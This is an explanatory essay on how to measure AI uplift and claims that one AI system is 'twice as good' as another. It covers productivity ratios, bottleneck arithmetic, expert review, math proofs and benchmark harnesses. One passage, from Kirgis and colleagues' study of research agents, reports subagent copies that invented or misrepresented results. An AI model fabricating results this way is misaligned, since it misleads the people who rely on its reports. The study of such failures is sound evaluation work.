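Uplift compares what people produce with AI to what they produce without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose it as a measure of how much AI helps people to cause harm, but the same ratio works for ordinary jobs:

uplift = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. Suppose people alone complete 10 tasks, the AI alone completes 40, and people with the AI complete 30. The uplift, which is the joint result divided by the result for people alone, is 3, but the people would have done better to leave the work to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest a second ratio, the joint result divided by the better of the other two results, which is 0.75 here.

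If people alone complete nothing, the uplift is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that people can now do something they could not do before. Their claim that uplift ratios are comparable whatever the underlying measure, including quality scores, is doubtful because quality scores have no true zero. A rise from 2 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 gives an uplift of 2, but on a scale from 0 to 4 the same improvement is a rise from 1 to 3, which gives an uplift of 3. Counts of finished tasks don't have this problem.

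Estimates of uplift often come from asking the people who use the AI. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and it expects the true uplift in March was somewhat below fourfold. It also cites research by METR showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

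Experiments with earlier tools found much smaller gains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster, and a study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. These results don't refute a poll's estimate for a much newer model, but they are a reason to seek further evidence.

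An estimate of uplift also has to specify which work it covers. Suppose an engineer spends nine hours on design and one hour on small scripts, and AI makes writing scripts ten times as fast. The same work now takes 9.1 hours, so the engineer is about 10% more productive. If the engineer then spends five hours on scripts and five on design, the output would have taken 55 hours without AI, and productivity appears to have risen 5.5-fold. Most of that increase consists of scripts the engineer didn't previously think were worth writing. In its poll, Anthropic asked staff about projects they would have worked on anyway, which avoids this inflation. Anthropic's example of more than 800 bug fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026 is harder to interpret. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but the company might never have paid anyone to do that.

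Greenblatt proposed a definition for AI research. AI accelerates research labour *Y* times if it helps an AI company build more powerful systems as much as having its employees work *Y* times faster would. The company may spend as much on running the AI as on salaries, and the baseline is the AI publicly available in January 2023. Accelerating labour threefold makes research less than three times as fast, because experiments still need computing power, which becomes a larger obstacle as labour speeds up.

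One of Greenblatt's readers objected that the baseline is hard to imagine. AI companies now use AI systems to generate training data and judge answers, and today's training methods might not work without them. A company without those systems might gain less from doubling the speed of its staff than from having even an old model. Greenblatt replied that he means only work that employees would otherwise do, and conceded that this makes the definition less precise. A version limited to research engineering would be easier to test, because a company could give AI to some engineers and not others.

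### When only part of the work speeds up

Suppose a software change takes ten hours, five to write and five to review. If AI makes the writing instantaneous, the change still takes five hours, so the work is at most twice as fast. In general, if a share *f* of the original time becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

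In computing, this is known as Amdahl's law. The denominator is the new time as a share of the old one.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

To double the speed of a whole job, AI has to speed up more than half of the work. That part has to become six times as fast if it makes up 60% of the work, or eleven times as fast if it makes up 55%.

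The formula also shows that going from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup on Anthropic's training task might speed up a whole project only slightly. If running such code takes up 10% of a project's time, making it 3 times as fast speeds up the project by 7%, and making it 52 times as fast speeds it up by 11%. Anthropic met such a limit when its engineers produced more code and reviewing it became a bottleneck.

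The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, one step after another. It gives the time needed to finish the old list of tasks, so it leaves out the value of new tasks that become worthwhile only once they are cheap. It also treats the slow part as fixed, although a company may find ways to shorten or drop reviews.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineering productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review. He and colleagues analysed data on 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

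The company reached its target, but AI may not account for all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of other developers there in the same months, to remove the effect of changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average factors of about 1.14 and 1.18, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods count part of AI's growing effect as a general change over time. Because developers chose when and how much to use AI, we can't tell from the data exactly how much of the increase it caused.

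When a number becomes a target, people may raise it without doing more work, such as by splitting each change in two. He and colleagues found little sign of this, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But the company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while automated reviews became common. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it would not reveal slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain.

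Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, it went from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, so the company spent about 12 times as much on the tool per pull request. That may still be worth the money if an engineer's monthly salary is many times $856, but anyone who claims that the company doubled its output should mention the added cost. He and his colleagues also acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the additional code accomplishes.

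### From lines of code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effects of AI tools further, through to software releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. A commit is a saved set of changes, a repository holds a project's code, and a release is a version packaged for users.

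| Measure of output | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues report that coding activity rose by 180%, a factor of 2.8, while releases rose by only 30%. A claim of doubling would therefore be true for commits but not for releases.

In the same data, autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%. Developers with all three generations of tools therefore made twice as many commits as they would have with autocomplete alone (2.8/1.4), but only about 1.2 times as many releases (1.3/1.1). A seller could also correctly say that the gain in commits was 4.5 times as large (180% instead of 40%), but that figure compares the increases in commits, not the total number of commits.

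Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by the human work that remains at each later stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. The elasticity describes how easily one can replace the other, and a value near zero means hardly at all. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is

*Y* = (½*A*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3),

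where *A* is the amount of code that reaches the stage, *H* is human effort, and both are 1 before AI arrives. If *A* doubles, output rises by 21%. If *A* grows without limit while *H* stays at 1, output rises by only 26%. This limit is lower than the twofold one for instantaneous coding in the previous example, because there people could spend the time they saved on reviewing, whereas here human effort at the later stage stays the same.

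Demirer and colleagues checked four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new applications had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data can't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use. The number of releases also doesn't reflect how much each one contains, so the true gain in useful software could be larger or smaller than 30%.

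### Anthropic's twofold threshold

For one "2x" claim, the choice between measuring activity and measuring results affects safety policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how the company handles severe risks from its models, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3 described the threshold as the compression of two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, crossing it commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned improvements in areas such as security and alignment.

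Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1, explaining that the earlier wording could have meant either doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. If the staff's median estimate of fourfold output were right, AI would already have more than doubled their productivity. But by the bottleneck formula, progress would double only if the work that became four times as fast had previously taken at least two-thirds of the time. If it had taken half, with the rest spent waiting for experiments, progress would be 1.6 times as fast.

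Anthropic checks whether progress is speeding up with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits one line to the scores of its leading models up to a chosen point and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump to Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.28. The highest comes from placing the break at Claude Opus 4.6, where the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The essay also makes its own estimate from scores read off the graph. They show a jump of about 8 points in two months, or about 48 points a year, which gives a ratio of about 3.

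Most of this range lies above two, but a steeper line doesn't show that the acceleration will last. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report on the model's abilities and risks, put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above the trend, within the usual error. It was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it could not change the slope of the leading models. It will take several more leading models to tell whether Mythos Preview was a single unusually strong model or the start of a lasting acceleration.

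A steeper line doesn't show the cause either, because a company can get the same jump without any help from AI by training a larger model or having a good idea. The threshold concerns acceleration attributable to AI, so Anthropic also has to judge how much its models contributed. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concludes that the model does not cross the threshold. It considers Opus 5 comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at AI research and not close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.

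Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts that a model about as capable as Mythos should get the same verdict, provided that Anthropic has checked whether half the price and somewhat higher speed change that verdict. These differences could change it, since a company can run twice as many copies for the same money. He also objects that the tests of autonomous work are saturated and that Anthropic is relying on "vibes".

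Similar complaints predate the current threshold. *wunan's shortform* includes comments by the researcher Hjalmar Wijk on the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. Wijk noted that Anthropic's tests of AI research were close to saturation. Heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. Wijk suspected these figures were inflated, but thought Anthropic had given very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration soon.

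Outsiders can't fully check the judgement, because some of the evidence is confidential. Anthropic shared some results of its internal monitoring for acceleration in a nonpublic document for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined the company's risk report of February 2026. Above all, the public evidence lacks an estimate of how fast the same staff would have progressed with the same computing power but without AI. Anthropic could partly estimate this by randomly withholding its newest model from some projects and comparing how long projects take with and without it. This would measure the uplift in labour more reliably than a poll does. To estimate the effect on the pace of progress, Anthropic would still need to know how much of its research time goes to work that the model can't speed up.

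## Expert judgement of complex work

Usually only an expert can tell whether a legal memo, a research paper or a treatment plan is any good. Such work has no answer key, because many different answers would be acceptable and quality has several dimensions with no agreed weights. Project times and release counts don't measure this quality.

Suppose an expert marks market analyses from two AI systems out of 10 for accuracy and clarity. System A gets 9 and 5, and system B gets 7 and 9. A leads by 7.8 to 7.6 if accuracy counts for 70% of the total, but B leads by 8 to 7 if both count equally. An investor and a newspaper editor could reasonably choose different weights, so even which system ranks higher depends on who will use the analysis.

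Developers often avoid this problem by testing only what a program can check. These tests are cheap and repeatable, but work can pass all of them and still be unusable.

### Code that passes its tests

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, 1.3 hours on average. In 38% of attempts, the agent's code passed the tests that came with the original human solutions. METR's staff then read 15 submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to make each of the four usable, about a third of the average time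 the maintainers had spent on a task.

These reviewers did not maintain the projects themselves, and they knew that an AI had written the code. By contrast, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches (proposed code changes) from five models without telling them who had written the code. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore counts 68% as a full score, so a model that satisfies the maintainers on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

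The choice of measure also changes how large an advance looks. On the 95 tasks in the sample, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 51 passing patches and Claude Opus 4 produced 60, but the share that the maintainers accepted barely rose. Much of Opus 4's code worked but was too badly written to merge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added only three more passing patches, but its code quality improved. The automatic tests therefore made the first advance look larger, and the second smaller, than the maintainers judged them to be.

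METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2025. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that led the field when released.

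Tests can also reject good work. As OpenAI points out, developers often write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests can be too strict for a different solution. METR found such a case in only 1 of the 27 issues it checked, but OpenAI's audit of the tasks that models failed most often found far more defects.

### How to run a blind comparison

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, uses experts' preferences instead of automatic tests. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote the tasks, which resemble their own work and require products such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation compare a model's product with a person's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie.

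An assessor can use the same method to compare two systems. The tasks should come from the work the claim concerns, and the assessor should choose them before seeing any results. The tasks should also be unpublished. In METR's 2025 comparison, the agent sometimes found the human solution online, so METR had to exclude those attempts.

Both systems and at least one professional then do every task with the same instructions and files. The professional's work shows how competent people perform and provides a check on the graders. If experts reject a third of the work their own profession has already accepted, as METR's maintainers did, nobody should expect a system to score close to 100%.

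Even with the names removed, experts may recognise a system's work by its layout or by stray files left behind. To check, the assessor can ask them to guess the source of each piece. If they guess right much more often than chance, the comparison was not blind.

The experts should compare the products in pairs, because choosing between two memos is easier than scoring one alone. They should also record their reasons and whether each product is usable as it stands, since a client may prefer one memo to another but be unable to send either.

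The assessor should also read the logs of what each system did to reach its result, because they can show that a system copied an answer or that a person stepped in when it was failing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports five cases in which an agent gave subtasks to copies of itself and the copies invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five, so a reader of the final papers would have seen no sign of them.

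A summary should report milestones and failures alongside any rate. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, prefers questions such as whether models know what they don't know and whether they can keep working in open-ended environments without getting stuck. He also repeats one user's account of Claude Opus 4.6, which set up a game of tic-tac-toe on an online whiteboard through the website's programming interface and then lost the game. An average would hide both the milestone of setting up the game and the failure of losing it.

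### How far experts agree

At least two experts should judge each pair independently, so that the assessor can measure how often they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading. If two experts each choose system B at random in 90% of cases, they will agree on 82% of pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

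It is 0 when experts agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree.

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested its reviewers in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees assess the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree on 62.5% of decisions, while the actual committees agreed on about 75%. This gives a kappa of about (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or one third.

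Careful experts can still disagree. One reviewer may value a new idea and another a thorough experiment. If their written reasons show this, the assessor should report the two preferences separately. If the reasons show only that reviewers noticed different mistakes, more reviewers per paper will make the average more reliable.

### Win rates near 100%

A win rate against professionals is informative while systems lose often, but becomes less so as it approaches 100%, partly because graders' mistakes, like errors in an answer key, obscure real improvement. If experts pick the worse product in 3% of pairs, a successor that cuts true losses from 4% to 1% will appear to cut them only from 6.8% to 3.9%. On 200 tasks, that is a difference of about six wins, which could easily be chance.

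Even with perfect graders, a win rate doesn't record how large each win was. A tax plan that saves a client £100 more than the professional's counts the same as one that saves £100,000 more. Once both systems beat the professional every time, the graders have to compare the two systems' work directly. This gives a preference rate for one system over the other, which an assessor can convert into odds or an Elo rating.

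Anyone who claims a doubled win rate should state whether it includes ties. A system that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 40% and loses 30% is level with the professionals, yet its developer could truthfully announce that it "wins or ties" 70% of the time.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

To find out whether AI agents can do original AI research, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. The first question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The second was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables have changed in character. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have looked up the findings or learned them in training.

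For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model credits, graphics processors for experiments and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

| Authors' marks | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
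| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1–6) | 2 | 1 |

Both papers received overall marks that are clear rejections. The personas paper's mark is twice the other paper's, but that does not make the paper twice as good, because the marks have no true zero.

The agents did all of the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 people who answered a question about this beforehand, 9 had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The organisers intervened only to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable text.

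The logs show where the research went wrong. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tables agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents finished with more than half of their credits unspent, even though their own reviewing programs kept rejecting their papers.

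A rerun of the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced many of the same faults. This agent spent its money too fast, using all $3,000 in just over two days, whereas the earlier agent had spent too slowly. It clearly improved on the earlier agent in one way, by finding real data that had changed over time instead of relying almost entirely on artificial changes.

Two rejections out of two are weak evidence about a success rate, since they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0% to about 84%. The reasons for rejection and the logs are more informative, because the same faults appeared in every run. However, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which may have affected how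 they designed the test and read the logs. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure. More capable models have appeared since, so the study is best used as a baseline. It would be a milestone if a later agent answered a comparable question to the satisfaction of the researchers who had originally answered it, whatever multiple the agent's other scores suggested.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

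The two research papers took their expert reviewers days to assess. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI gave mathematicians much more to assess when it published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. The manuscripts contain 372 groups of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI described the collection as raw research data and acknowledged that results without such a proof might contain errors.

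Errors soon emerged in some of OpenAI's manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised another 14, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit.

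The three withdrawals and 14 revisions make up 2.4% of the manuscripts. This figure counts only the faults that somebody has found, so it is not an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof.

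Experts also disagreed about how well the model had written the manuscripts. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. A proof that is hard to understand can be of little use to people who want to build on it, even if it is correct.

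The number of results doesn't give a success rate either. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it considered significant enough. Dividing the 372 groups of results by the 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but one group may cover several problems, some results may be wrong, and OpenAI may have left out correct but minor ones. Sutherland has asked the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. If the next model produced 744 groups, OpenAI could claim twice the output, but to claim twice the success rate it would have to give both models the same problems and budget and have reviewers apply the same standard to both sets of answers.

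Expert review is slow. First Proof, a project by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that the people who posed them have already solved. In the first round, according to The Sociable, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI attempted the same problems with an internal model and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without experts. For the second round, Scientific American reports, the organisers paid specialists, who met at Harvard for two days to do reviews that usually take half a year or more per proof.

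OpenAI changed its approach for three more results later in October. One is a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists will examine the proof, including two who helped develop the hypothesis in 1999, and that OpenAI has published the text and a Lean version. Another concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI is keeping that 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Until others can read it, an assessor should list it as a claim and leave it out of any count of solved problems.

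### When the system knows more than its graders

Mathematicians could find the wrong sign because they understood the argument around it. Doctors cannot check an answer this way in Manheim's example of a cancer that none of them can see on the scan. Suppose radiologists find signs of cancer on 50 of 1,000 scans. System A marks the same 50, and system B marks those and ten more. Judged by the radiologists' labels, A makes no mistakes and B makes ten. If the ten extra patients all develop a visible cancer within a year, then A missed ten cases and B missed none.

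Evaluators can therefore use later outcomes to correct experts' judgements of diagnoses, provided somebody keeps the rejected answers and checks them. Treatments are harder to judge, as Manheim points out. If a system recommends a drug that doctors consider unsuitable, they will not prescribe it, and nobody will learn whether it would have worked. A randomised trial could settle the question, but doctors would agree to one only if they already thought the drug reasonably safe, so the recommendations on which the system is furthest ahead of them would not be tested.

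Another advantage of outcomes is that many are counts, which can support a claim such as "twice as good". Manheim considers self-driving cars superhumanly safe because they have fewer accidents than human drivers. A fleet with half as many accidents per mile has halved something people care about. But the result holds only for the conditions tested. These cars have to keep to speed limits, so we can't tell from their record whether they would remain safer at much higher speeds.

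In the few fields where formal proof is available, it offers more certainty than outcomes do. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results from an early version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each argument. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that an expert who trusts Lean only has to check that twelve formal statements mean what the authors intend, instead of checking 249 pages.

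In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team later showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen still thinks the code reflects a genuine solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. The Lean check therefore gave readers reason to believe the theorem, but it did not verify the paper's argument.

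Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it, so those judgements need someone who knows the literature. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, experts objected that the ten August results used earlier arguments without acknowledging them. A year earlier, OpenAI staff had announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of these problems, explained that the model had found existing papers he had missed.

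Consistency checks can reveal errors even when no one knows the right answer. If a system gives an event a 40% chance of happening by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2035, at least one of the figures is wrong. An assessor can write many such pairs of questions, or give the system the same medical case twice with irrelevant details changed. If the answers contradict each other in 30 of 200 pairs, at least 30 of the 400 answers (7.5%) are wrong. Hansen's comparison of the paper with the Lean code was a consistency check, and it revealed a mismatch that the Lean check could not detect.

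Counting contradictions gives only a lower limit on errors, because a system can give the same wrong answer every time. Halving the contradictions therefore doesn't prove that the errors have halved. Consistency and accuracy can also improve at different rates. Kirgis reports that in his research with colleagues at Princeton, newer models were much more accurate on a benchmark of reasoning and web search, but hardly more consistent when they repeated the same task.

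### AI critics and AI judges

An AI can also look for mistakes, so that the expert only has to decide whether each objection is right, which is often easier than finding the mistake. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the original authors later made, such as that examples were hand-picked and conclusions went beyond the evidence. But they listed these alongside many minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded to the minor ones.

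Kirgis and colleagues also warn that both papers were bad, so the reviewers may have recognised poor work or simply rejected everything. To find out which, an assessor can give an AI critic a mixture of sound papers and copies with planted errors, then count the errors it finds and the correct passages it objects to. The assessor can use the same papers to test whether experts find more errors with the critic's help. *To Err Is Human* (2025) notes that only a few papers have evaluated how well language models detect errors.

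An AI's objection is weak evidence until someone has checked it. The Information Age article describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's prominent results, and the model called the proof "a serious hallucination". The result may be wrong, or the weaker model may have failed to follow it. An expert who understands neither the proof nor the objection can't tell which.

Some assessors let a language model judge which of two answers is better. Such judges tend to favour the answer they see first, longer answers and answers written in their own style. The assessor can show each pair in both orders and discard verdicts that change with the order. The assessor can also pad an answer with empty sentences to see whether it starts to win. Using a judge from a third developer reduces the risk that one system wins because it writes like the judge. These checks matter when a newer system writes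 much longer answers than its predecessor, because its higher win rate may reflect only their length.

AI judges also differ in how strict they are. In the shadow evaluations, one external reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts that the other reviewers criticised heavily, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. An assessor should therefore have experts judge a random sample of the same comparisons and report how often the AI judge agrees with them. If the experts can't tell which product is better, agreement with them doesn't show that the AI judge is right.

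### Comparing the size of steps

Expert judgement may not satisfy a buyer who wants to know whether a system is twice as good, because no expert can say how many times better one research paper is than another. But experts can often say which of two improvements was larger. Suppose an editor has worked with drafts from three successive systems, A, B and C. She had to rewrite A's drafts completely, add a few paragraphs to B's, and make only light corrections to C's. She may be confident that the step from A to B was larger than the step from B to C without being able to say by how much.

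Her judgement gives more than a ranking but less than an interval scale. It would fit values of 1, 3 and 4 for A, B and C, where the first step is twice as large as the second, but also 1, 9 and 10, where it is eight times as large. If the systems came out the same length of time apart, she can therefore say that progress on her drafts has slowed, but she can't give a rate.

Experts can combine several such judgements to set a limit on a multiple. Suppose that, in another field, they find the step from B to C larger than the step from A to B. The distance from A to C must then be more than twice the distance from A to B. The experts can say that the field has more than doubled its progress since A, as long as they add that they are measuring from A. This doesn't make C twice as good as B, because the starting point is arbitrary, as it is with the ECI.

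This reasoning assumes that steps add up like distances, which an assessor can test. Suppose experts find the step from A to B larger than the step from D to E, and the step from B to C larger than the step from E to F. They should then also find the step from A to C larger than the step from D to F. If they often break this rule, the assessor can safely report only the ranking of the systems. The experts should also compare saved work from every system, with the names removed, because people who rely on their memory of an old system may have forgotten how poor it was.

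Some decisions require only knowing which improvements are larger. A safety institute could decide to repeat all its tests whenever experts judge a new model's advance to be larger than the previous one. A company deciding how much to pay needs an amount, which experts can supply if the question has a natural unit. For example, they can time how long they take to repair each system's drafts instead of grading them. If a lawyer needs 40 minutes to get a usable contract from the older system's drafts and 20 minutes with the newer system, including time spent rewriting discarded drafts, the repair time has halved.

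## Two recent models compared step by step

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The two models have published scores on many of the same tests, so they are a good example for working out whether one model is twice as good as another. The scores give multiples from 0.8 to 51, depending on the test and the type of ratio.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores for both models on 23 measures. A higher score is better on 22 of them. Of those 22, Astra scores at least twice as high as Opus 5 on three, and Opus 5 leads on four, one of them by only 0.1 points. The median ratio of Astra's score to Opus 5's is 1.06, but OpenAI chose which tests to include.

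### Step 1: match the conditions

Costa treats a score as the combined result of a model, a test version, a way of running the model, a budget and a judge, on a certain date. Two models' scores are comparable only if everything else is the same. The way of running the model includes the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools and manages its memory.

The results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness matters. This benchmark, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. OpenAI's table gives 99.9% for Astra and 30.2% for Opus 5, a ratio of 3.3, but the two models used different harnesses.

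ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

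Other models benefit from a better harness too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports tests of the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, a factor of 2.9, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

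Opus 5 also scored 100% on all 25 public games when it used the harness from *Kepler* (Wu, 2026), in which the model writes its theory of each game as a program and checks it against what happens. It got the same result with the visual harness in *VISTA* (2026), and NVIDIA reports a rise from 30% to 100% with its own agent system.

| Comparison on ARC-AGI-3 | Opus 5 | Astra | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
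| Standard harness for Opus 5, Provider Adapter for Astra | 30.16% | 99.9% | 3.31 |
| Standard harness, highest published scores | 30.16% | 62.7% | 2.08 |
| Standard harness, both at "high" effort | 30.16% | 54.8% | 1.82 |
| Wu's harness for Opus 5, Provider Adapter for Astra | 100% (public games) | 99.9% (hidden games) | 1.00 |

The last row doesn't show that the models are equal, because they played different games. As *Continual-ARC* (2026) notes, nobody outside ARC Prize can use the hidden games, so other developers have to test their harnesses on the public ones. These are now too easy to separate good systems. In Wu's final runs with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 48 of the 50 results were perfect, although the two models had scored 30% and 8% on the hidden games with the official harness. Wu also rejected an earlier perfect run because the game's source code had leaked to the agent.

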